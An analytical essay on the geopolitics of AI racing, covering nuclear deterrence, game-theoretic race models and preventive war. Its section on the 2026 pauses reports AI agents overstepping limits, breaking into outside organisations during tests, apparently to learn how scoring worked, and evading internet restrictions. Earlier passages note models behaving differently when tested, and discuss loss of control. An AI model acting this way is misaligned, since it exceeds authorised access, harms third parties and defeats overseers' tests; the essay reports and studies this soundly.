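A decisive advantage would be hardest to gain over a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that a country with nuclear weapons can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy, 2% of China's population and 7% of the United States' population. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it, but now its bombs are enough to deter an invasion.

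Fearon compares conventional wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still raise that risk, and may do so if it cares more about the outcome. AI that produced a larger economy or a better army would therefore help a country much less in a conflict between nuclear powers than in a conventional war.

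AI could change this only if it made possible either a first strike that left the victim unable to retaliate or an almost perfect defence against nuclear attack. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. He compares some claims about AI to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that no useful discussion of policy is possible if AI can do anything that physics allows, so he looks for limits that would apply to any AI. For example, no AI could predict which route an army will take if its general chooses by tossing a coin in private.

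Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be real even if people find it hard to imagine. They suggest that humans wondering whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how people might defeat them. The analogy is a fair warning against being certain that superintelligence could not do this. But it gives supporters of racing no grounds for confidence that it could, because a gorilla could not know that people would win either.

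### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI might find hidden submarines and truck-mounted missile launchers by combining faint signals from sonar, radar, satellites and intercepted messages (sensor fusion). If it could track all of them at once, an attacker could try to destroy them before they fired. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make such an attack possible, after decades in which no nuclear power could safely disarm another.

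To be confident of destroying every mobile launcher, the attacker would need near-perfect reliability against each one. If it has a 99% chance of finding and destroying each of 100 launchers, and the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With a 99.99% chance for each launcher, the probability rises to about 99%.

A leader considering an attack would need to know which of those figures was right. Exercises against the country's own submarines and trucks would help a little, but no one can rehearse the actual attack on the enemy's forces. Fearon doubts that any AI could estimate the chance of success for a plan with thousands of uncertain steps. Failures might also be linked, since one mistaken assumption about the enemy's decoys could let dozens of launchers survive.

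An attacker may not need to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale describes an attack that destroys almost all of them, so that the attacker escapes unacceptable damage. But if a rival had 300 warheads, an attack that destroyed 95% of them would still leave 15, enough to devastate 15 cities. Patell and Guest conclude that an attacker could reduce the expected retaliation to a tolerable level only if several difficult technical conditions all held.

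The defender can also make the task harder in many ways, such as building more decoys, keeping bombers in the air and hiding spare weapons underground. Fearon relays a colleague's suggestion that if AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. A country could use its own AI to improve these deceptions, even if that AI were not the best.

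Fearon also relies on the researcher Edward Geist, who argues that no computer can solve the sensor-fusion problem because it is too complex and some of the information is missing. The argument about missing information is stronger. Computers often find good approximate answers to problems that are too complex to solve perfectly, such as planning delivery routes. But no amount of computing can locate a submarine if no sensor has picked up any trace of it.

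### Missile defence

Aschenbrenner expects AI to improve the sensors and guidance that missile defences depend on, and he expects robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country with truly effective missile defence could strike first without fearing retaliation, even if its strike missed some of the enemy's weapons.

An imperfect first strike and imperfect missile defences could therefore be dangerous together. If a first strike left a rival with 15 warheads and missile defences stopped 90% of them, only one or two would get through on average. Analysts can miss this danger if they assess the strike and the defences separately.

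Fearon answers that attackers have cheap ways to defeat a shield. Some hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably while flying at more than five times the speed of sound. So can fractional orbital weapons, which travel part of the way around the Earth in orbit before coming down. Attackers can also use decoys, which the defender must tell apart from real weapons. Fearon thinks enough decoys would soon make this impossible for any computer.

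A country can also avoid the shield. Fearon suggests that it might smuggle small bombs into a rival's cities, perhaps along drug-smuggling routes, or release underwater drones near its ports. He cites as a precedent a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields with drones that agents had smuggled deep into Russia. AI might help border guards find such weapons, but they would have to find every one. Smuggling bombs would also be dangerous because a government that discovered one might conclude that an attack was about to begin.

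Russia has already developed a weapon similar to the underwater option, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon that missile defences cannot stop. Fearon traces it partly to Russian worries about American missile defence and the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited such defences. The withdrawal took effect in 2002, but President Vladimir Putin did not present the weapon until 2018.

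That delay is the best argument against relying on countermeasures. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a hypothetical in which the United States had a fully working intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. The Soviets could have fixed this weakness by building submarines, but perhaps not in time. New military technology has usually arrived slowly enough for rivals to protect their nuclear forces, but automated military research might change that.

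The time a rival needs depends on the forces it already has. Russia, with submarines, mobile missiles, bombers and hundreds of silos, is a much harder target than a country with a few dozen warheads in known locations. Fearon limits his claim to countries that have prepared their forces to survive an attack. A country with a small or badly protected arsenal could lose its deterrent much earlier.

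### Stopping the order to fire

A cyberattack might disarm a rival by cutting the links between its leaders and its missile crews, without destroying any missiles. It would need no new factories, so a country could prepare it secretly and act soon after a breakthrough in AI. Weisiger considers cyberspace the area where AI could most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin.

The usual defence is an air gap, which keeps a computer physically separate from outside networks. Weisiger says that AI has no reliable way to cross one. But attackers have crossed air gaps before. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site whose control systems had no internet connection. Someone probably carried it in on a USB drive. An attack across an air gap depends on people and equipment at the target, which AI may help to exploit without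 guaranteeing success.

Nuclear forces cannot cut every connection, because submarines and mobile launchers have to receive orders by radio. Fearon suggests protecting those orders with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper, which a hacker cannot read remotely. Crews can also have instructions to follow if orders stop arriving. For example, each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister saying what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

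Even a successful cyberattack on communications would probably disrupt them only temporarily. The attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before technicians repaired the damage, which again raises the problem of finding every submarine and truck. Delaney also considers using tiny drones to set off small explosions that block the missiles' launch mechanisms. He thinks this too would be unlikely to stop every launch, and dozens of warheads might remain.

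Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, though he adds that nuclear weapons might not then be among anyone's five biggest problems. Short of that, AI could improve the odds of a successful first strike against today's nuclear forces, but success would still be far from certain.

### Wars that fall short of conquest

A country with the stronger army can still fail to get what it wants. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Weisiger argues that something other than a lack of military power stopped the United States from imposing its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq. He thinks AI could make occupation harder, because people who suspected that every message came from an enemy's AI might resist more stubbornly.

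Supporters of the decisive-advantage argument can reply that American patience limited the United States in these wars more than its military power did. The United States could have used much more force but chose not to. Mateusz's other example, the Indian Ocean island of North Sentinel, has the same weakness. Its inhabitants have driven off outsiders with Stone Age weapons, but India protects them by law and does not want to conquer them.

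Delaney distinguishes between decisive and overwhelming advantages. A country with a decisive advantage is almost certain to achieve its aims, but it might still suffer heavy losses, such as the destruction of some of its cities by nuclear weapons. Only an overwhelming advantage would let it succeed with few losses. Most governments would probably give up many of their aims rather than lose a city. Between 1945 and 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet the Soviet Union took control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

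AI could give one side a smaller but still important advantage in a limited war. Drones helped Azerbaijan retake territory around Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces, and Fearon expects early users of AI on the battlefield to make comparable gains. He thinks AI will generally favour the defender, because attackers have to cross open ground while better sensors and weapons search for them. Weisiger similarly writes that an AI could find a way to minimise losses when attacking prepared defences, but that the losses would still be heavy. Germany's attack on France in 1940 was a brilliant gamble that could have ended with the German army surrounded, and a cleverer planner could not have removed that risk.

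A temporary advantage might matter a great deal in a conflict over Taiwan. Fearon notes that better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on the island. But China already has enough missiles to threaten those forces, and the United States could make the forces harder to hit by spreading them out and moving them around. He is less sure about the effect of a one-sided cyber advantage. A country that could remove every intruder from its own networks while shutting down its enemy's command systems might gain greatly in the short run. It might then be able to take an island, though not to conquer a nuclear-armed rival, and the rival would have to decide whether to risk nuclear war to get the island back.

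## Does racing make dangerous AI more likely?

A company can usually finish an AI system sooner by testing it less. Much of that testing concerns alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train AI partly by rewarding it for good results, and a capable system may earn the reward in ways they didn't want. Rendall and colleagues add that trainers can see what an AI does but mostly not why, so a system that behaves well in training may behave differently afterwards. Frontier models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result.

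People might be unable to correct or switch off a superintelligence that had the wrong goals. Researchers call this loss of control, and they disagree about how likely it is. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, 40% saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, but an AI could seek power and fail to get it.

A race could make loss of control more likely by leaving less time for alignment research and drawing money and staff away from it. Rendall and colleagues also expect racing countries to keep more secrets and find it harder to cooperate on safety research. Opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite foreign competition as a reason not to regulate. Several researchers have tried to work out how much safety a competitor would give up, using game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice.

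### Speed against safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

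Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. The follower's AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the follower. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

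s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it sets its safety level at its lead divided by enmity (s = Δ/e), or chooses complete safety if Δ/e is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, its safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader takes every precaution. In the first two cases, the leader accepts a risk of disaster even though the follower never overtakes it.

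The model's finding that danger rises with enmity and falls as the lead grows is more useful than its percentages. These are not forecasts, because nobody can measure a real lead of 0.2 or a real enmity of 0.5. The model also assumes that less safety always means more speed, but in practice an unreliable AI can slow its developers down, and a careless company may face legal penalties or lose customers.

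### More teams and better information

Extra competitors usually make the race more dangerous because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. If every team knows the others' capabilities and considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge.

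However, they found that adding teams makes the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety. Teams that know only their own capability cut corners only if they are weak, and a weak team is less likely to beat a larger field.

The paper's most surprising result is that disaster is least likely when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own. For two teams at full enmity, with capabilities between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a zero chance of disaster in that case, 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. A leader that learns its rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut safety, whereas a team that knows neither capability gains too little from cutting it. When enmity is low and capability matters little, however, disaster can be less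 likely if both teams know both capabilities than if each knows only its own.

If this held in the real world, inspections that revealed each country's progress might do harm. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) reaches a more encouraging result. In its model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety drastically. On balance, public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. The race in *Racing to the Precipice* is as decisive as possible, since the team with the higher score always wins. Openness about progress is therefore most dangerous if a lead of weeks would decide the race.

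### When safety research backfires

In both of these models, a state chooses how much safety to give up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) instead consider whether a state will deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. They find that making the riskiest technologies safer can bring less benefit than expected, or even increase the total risk, if states were not already using them. This is because of risk compensation, in which people take more risks when each risk seems smaller, as a driver with better brakes might drive faster.

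Research that makes an AI system safer can still raise the overall chance of disaster. Suppose a country has an old military AI with a 2% chance of causing a disaster and a more powerful new one with a 20% chance, and it decides the new one is too dangerous to use. Researchers then halve the new system's risk to 10%. The country now thinks the risk is worth taking and switches, so the chance of disaster rises from 2% to 10%. If the country had already been using the new system, the same research would have reduced the chance from 20% to 10%.

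Safety research is therefore most clearly valuable when rivals are already using their most dangerous systems, or when the research makes those systems at least as safe as the alternatives. Partial progress is less reliable, because a cautious government could rely on a test that catches only half of an AI's dangerous behaviour and deploy the AI too soon. That risk is a poor reason to stop safety research, since most states that want powerful AI will probably build some version anyway, but it is a reason to judge the research by what governments will do with it.

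*Safety Not Guaranteed* also argues that a race can be more dangerous when one state is somewhat behind than when the two are level. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state will not use a risky technology until it catches up. But a highly hostile state that is only somewhat behind may cut corners because it has little other hope of winning, so catching up would lower the risk to both. American chip controls could therefore make the race safer if they left China too far behind to compete, but more dangerous if they left it close enough to try to win by cutting corners.

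A little evidence from real people suggests that falling behind encourages unsafe development. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but it added to a risk to the player that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Players chose it more often when they were falling behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. These findings come from exploratory analysis, which is better at suggesting ideas than at confirming them. The players also endangered only themselves, whereas a country that loses control of its AI could endanger everyone.

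### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing to superintelligence should oppose the race. That case assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions hold, a racing state would have to overcome three dangers.

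One is war, because a rival that understood the stakes might attack before the project was complete. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this:

- The rival does not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then it isn't racing, and the state has no need to beat it.
- The project stays secret, which is unlikely when it needs huge data centres.
- The rival expects to win. But it will expect this only if the race is close, which leaves no time to spare for safety.

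If the project survived, the state could lose control of its AI. An AI that could defeat every army could also destroy the state that built it. The very fast progress needed for a decisive lead would leave developers little time to replace control methods that had stopped working.

A country that races to build superintelligence to protect its democracy from China could lose that democracy even if it keeps the AI under control. The few people who commanded the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier.

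This argument assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Without that advantage, the three dangers would be smaller, but states would also have less reason to race. Some danger would remain, since an AI could do terrible damage without being able to defeat every army.

The assumption that states want only to survive is also doubtful. Some leaders want dominance or prestige, and may prefer winning alone to mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman are too quick to say that a state has no reason to race against a rival that does not understand the stakes, because the state might want to finish before the rival understands them.

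They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, like the earlier model in which two countries both preferred restraint but neither knew what the other would do. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If the chance that the rival will race is p, racing is worth 2 − p on average and holding back is worth 10 − 10p. Racing is better only when p exceeds 8/9, or about 89%, so even imperfect inspections might be enough to prevent a race. But the threshold depends heavily on the scores chosen, and in the earlier model it was only a third.

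Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which a rational state would race. The United States is close to superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control if it continues. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad, so it continues. It would stop only if it thought the chance of China going ahead was below 10%. If it thought the chance of losing control was 1%, it would have to be more than 99% sure that China would hold back.

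Confidence in safety methods makes restraint much harder. *The Manhattan Trap* is most persuasive to governments that already think superintelligence would be hard to control, and those governments may already be the most inclined to hold back.

### Three risks of an American race

Rendall and colleagues also warn of three risks, though slightly different ones. By racing, the United States could lose to China, provoke a war or lose control of the AI. Losing counts as a risk of racing because an American sprint could draw in China, which does not now seem to be trying to win.

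A government acting alone cannot easily reduce all three risks. If it speeds up, it is less likely to lose the race but more likely to lose control of its AI. If it slows down while its rival continues, it has more time for safety work but is more likely to lose the race. A very large lead would reduce both of these risks, but it might give a rival the strongest reason to attack.

Rendall and colleagues think loss of control could be the worst outcome, and they describe a "unilateralist's curse" that makes it more likely, in which the least cautious developer can decide the result for everyone. Suppose ten developers have each built a dangerous system, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases its system is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries,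 several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes could have afforded to build today's frontier AI, but cheaper methods would let more of them try.

### Can a leader spend its lead on safety?

Supporters of a strong American lead reply that the country in front can be careful without falling behind. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Joe Biden on AI, has argued that a large lead can be used to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner's version of the argument, in which the United States could "cash in" parts of its lead to do extra alignment work during an intelligence explosion.

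The formula in *Racing to the Precipice* supports the idea that a larger lead leaves more room for safety. At full enmity, a leader whose lead grows from 0.2 to 0.6 can triple its safety level. Similarly, a country seven months ahead could spend six months on a control problem and still finish first. If the problem took a year, the country would have to choose between solving it and staying ahead.

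The strategy also fails if a rival steals the leader's models. It is harder to carry out when the leader has close competitors in its own country. An American laboratory might be seven months ahead of every Chinese one but only two weeks ahead of another American one. It could not safely slow down for seven months unless its American competitors did too, which might require the government to step in.

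Whoever is ahead must also choose to use the lead to make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed the US government would make safety an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has pursued dominance and shown little concern about aligning superintelligence. The administration's June 2026 memorandum did require military AI to be controllable, but this is much easier to achieve with current AI than with superintelligence.

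Another argument for racing is that if a careful developer dropped out, a careless rival might win. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI when it doesn't hurry, and a careless one has a 40% chance. If the careful developer quits, the risk is 40%. If it stays in, the race might raise these risks to 20% and 50%. With a 70% chance that the careful developer wins, the total risk is then 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 50%, or 29%, which is lower than if it had quit. But if both developers stayed in and agreed not to hurry, with the same chances of winning, the risk would be only 19%.

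This is a strong argument against one careful developer giving up. Its weakness is that almost every developer can believe it is the careful one. If two equally careless companies reason this way, both will hurry without making the world safer.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills that should have been isolated. METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked. Rendall and colleagues cite the case as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get reward. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

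Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its "Path to Astra" (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in work on its most capable models after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in September.

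The pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic view of racing. OpenAI and Anthropic were close competitors, and the formula s = Δ/e predicts almost no safety in a very close race between hostile teams. The formula leaves out other reasons for a company to be careful, which can come from lawsuits, regulators, customers and employees. The people in charge may also want to avoid a disaster. A secret government programme would face less of the outside pressure.

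But the companies stopped only after something had gone wrong, and the summer pauses lasted weeks. On 3 September, six days after the hold on its largest training run ended, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model to be rated "critical" for hacking ability on the company's own scale. Both companies paused during the same summer, so neither fell far behind the other. The pauses are therefore weak evidence about whether a company, let alone a country, would stop for a year while its rival continued.

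In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts, and it helps explain why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down together.

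## Could fear of falling behind start a war?

Unlike a company, a country that falls behind in AI can attack the leader while it still has a chance of winning. Such a preventive war could start without any new quarrel if a government expected to be much weaker later. Political scientists were studying wars of this kind long before AI, and one of their main explanations is that a country growing stronger can't convincingly promise not to use its advantage later.

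### Why a rising state's promises fail

War destroys lives and wealth, so some peaceful deal should in principle leave both sides better off than fighting. In his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", James Fearon asked why states don't always find that deal. Part of his answer is that they know things about their own strength that their rivals don't, and have reasons to bluff. He also described a commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself to keep a deal that will later stop suiting it, because no court can force a great power to comply.

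The problem is serious when power shifts quickly. A rising state can promise to be generous later, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and both sides know this in advance. The declining state fights because it fears the terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 in each of two periods, such as influence over a region in this decade and the next. A war now would settle both periods, so the winner would get 2. The declining state would win with a probability of 0.6, and the war would do it 0.1 worth of damage whether it won or lost. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 to that state.

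If the declining state keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole stake, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period, the rising state will offer it only what it could get by fighting then. If its chance of winning has dropped to 0.05, fighting would be worth 0.05 − 0.1, which is negative, so it will get nothing. Peace is then worth at most 1 in total, and the declining state attacks now. If its later chance of winning is 0.3, fighting would still be worth 0.2, so peace can be worth up to 1.2 and it has no reason to attack.

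A higher cost of war changes the result. If war costs 0.5, as a nuclear war might or worse, peace is better in both cases:

| Cost of war | Later chance of winning | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Only the first row ends in war, though both states would do better under an enforceable deal. If war also lowers the rising state's payoff by 0.1, that state expects 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting. Suppose it could commit to giving up the whole stake now and another 0.2 later. The declining state would get 1.2 and the rising state 0.8, so each would be 0.1 better off than at war. The deal fails because nothing would make the rising state give up the 0.2 when the time came. Neither state has misjudged the other, so better intelligence would not prevent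 the war.

A state that expects to get nothing later attacks only if its present chance of winning is above (1 + c)/2, where c is the cost of war. This threshold is 55% if c is 0.1 and 75% if c is 0.5. If c is 1 or more, the state does not attack even if it is certain to win.

### Would leaders see the lead and believe in it?

Fear of falling behind in AI could start a war only if a government believed its strength was about to collapse. That belief matters more than whether its rival's lead is real.

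Rendall and colleagues note that assessments of AI are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could disagree about which of them is stronger. Secret cyberattacks make this worse, because a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its systems. Bad information might then lead both sides to go to war expecting to win, even if neither feared falling behind.

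But a government that can't see a rival's lead has no reason to panic about it. Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely, and thinks that whether Beijing feels threatened will depend largely on whether the threat is real.

Foreign governments may also treat a company's lead in AI as its government's lead. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that became better than any human at the board game Go. The military researchers saw the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A product launch meant to impress investors could therefore alarm a foreign military.

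Several analysts think leaders should not be alarmed. Weisiger writes that governments will have less reason to attack early if they accept that the military benefits of being first are easy to overstate. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat, partly because American nuclear weapons keep the United States secure. An American president who agreed would have little reason to start a war over AI. But Chinese leaders have to judge American intentions from what Americans say, and Trump has spoken of AI as a contest to be won.

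### When a preventive attack is likeliest

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios in which the arrival of AGI might tempt a state into a preventive war. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published a version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which reaches the same conclusions.

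Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the study at length in his newsletter. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, the risk depends on four things:

- what kind of shift in power a state expects
- how well the different ways of preventing it would work
- how much they would cost
- how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems, whether as a war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger

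The worked example covers the first and third of these and assumes the other two, namely that a war would settle the matter and that the rising state would take all it could. If a leader doubts either assumption, waiting becomes more attractive.

Leaders are most likely to attack when they believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, countries that are behind can expect to catch up. Clark warns that people who advise governments could make leaders more willing to attack by persuading them that AI will be extremely powerful.

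Before attacking, even a frightened leader would have to think that force could stop the rival without leading to a general war. If the rival has nuclear weapons, the leader would have to believe that it is hostile enough to destroy the leader's country once it can, yet restrained enough not to use those weapons after an attack on its most important project. These beliefs are hard to reconcile, which is a good reason to accept the study's low estimate, though leaders under pressure do not always notice when their beliefs conflict.

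The worked example also suggests why a state with a monopoly might be more likely to attack than a state trying to prevent one. The state with the monopoly may already have a high chance of winning with few losses, and it knows it will lose this advantage when its rival catches up. A state trying to prevent a monopoly is usually behind, so it would be attacking a stronger enemy. On this reasoning, the United States could be more likely to attack China just after building AGI than China would be to attack the United States just before.

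Some Americans already discuss such an attack. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS study of AGI, reportedly thinks Washington should in some circumstances consider military strikes on Chinese data centres, including before China has AGI. He also reportedly says planners would have to consider the risk of a general war.

### What happened with nuclear programmes

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly after 1945, although some prominent people urged a preventive war. It had few bombs at first, and American intelligence misjudged how long the monopoly would last. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought the Soviets would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, but they tested one in August 1949.

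Washington came closer to attacking China. In July 1963 President John F. Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept an American attack on it. Khrushchev showed no interest. American planners studied options including bombing, but a State Department analysis argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month. Less than eight years later, President Richard Nixon visited Beijing to improve relations. The Americans who had expected a nuclear China to be intolerable were wrong, and a preventive war based on their mistake could not have been undone.

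On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. The raid did not start a wider war, but Iraq then set up a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors uncovered most of it only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein try harder to get one. Israel had a clearer success in 2007, when it destroyed a reactor that Syria never rebuilt.

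Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. An early American intelligence assessment suggested that the attacks had set the Iranian programme back by only months, but the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. The bombing damaged buildings and equipment but also made the rest of the programme harder to monitor, and international inspectors could no longer verify where Iran kept more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

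Nearly everyone believes Israel has nuclear weapons, so in all these cases the country that attacked or considered attacking already had the bomb and wanted to keep a rival from getting it. This fits the RAND finding about monopolies. These cases are less useful for judging the risk of war between the United States and China, because none of the targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons. No state is known to have bombed a nuclear-armed country to stop it from developing a new weapon.

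### Could an attack stop an AI programme?

A large data centre is easy to find and hard to protect. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. If training a frontier model depended on two or three enormous sites, an attacker might stop it by destroying the sites or the power stations that supply them.

The model itself would be harder to destroy because, unlike a reactor, its weights can be copied onto ordinary drives and kept in many places. The researchers would also still know how they built it. After an attack, the government might move the project to military sites and give the researchers everything they asked for, much as Iraq did after Osirak.

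An attack would therefore probably delay an AI programme without ending it. But a year's delay could matter much more in a race measured in months than it did to Israel in 1981. If the attacker could use the year to build AGI first, it might consider the attack a success even if its rival recovered completely. It would think this only if it were close to AGI itself and expected its own data centres to survive the retaliation.

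Clark reports that the RAND study recommends dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that no single site is vital. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter its adversaries' new military uses of AI. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whichever way the race goes, rather than to win it or slow it down.

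Resilience reduces the reward for attacking, but it takes years to build, and a rival that sees the work under way might attack before it is finished. Hardening may also look like preparation for war, since a country planning to attack would protect its own data centres first. These dangers are smaller than that of leaving a few vital sites exposed in a crisis, but they are a reason to start early and explain the purpose. Hardening would also weaken any deterrence based on a standing threat of sabotage.

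### Taiwan

China could also try to slow American AI without attacking the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so a Chinese blockade could stop TSMC's factories there without damaging them. An invasion would probably stop them for much longer. Even if China captured them intact, they would need foreign machines, parts and software to keep running.

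China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI boom, so AI adds a motive to a conflict that already exists. In the worked example, a Chinese leader who expects Taiwan's chips to give the United States an overwhelming lead has a reason to act while the Chinese armed forces still have a good chance of success. An American president with the same expectation would have a stronger reason to defend the island.

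Export controls can make this danger worse. If Chinese companies cannot buy the best chips that TSMC makes, China loses less if the factories stop. The American decision to sell China H200 chips, which TSMC also makes, gives Chinese companies more to lose. New TSMC factories in Arizona would make the United States less vulnerable to a blockade of Taiwan, but Beijing might wonder whether they would also make Americans less willing to fight for the island.

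A blockade would, however, be a slow way to stop an American sprint to superintelligence. Chips already in American data centres would keep working, so an intelligence explosion that began soon afterwards might finish before the shortage mattered. China has a stronger motive for a blockade if it expects a contest lasting many years, in which each new generation of models needs new chips. But a long contest would also give China more time to improve its own chips, which is a reason to wait.

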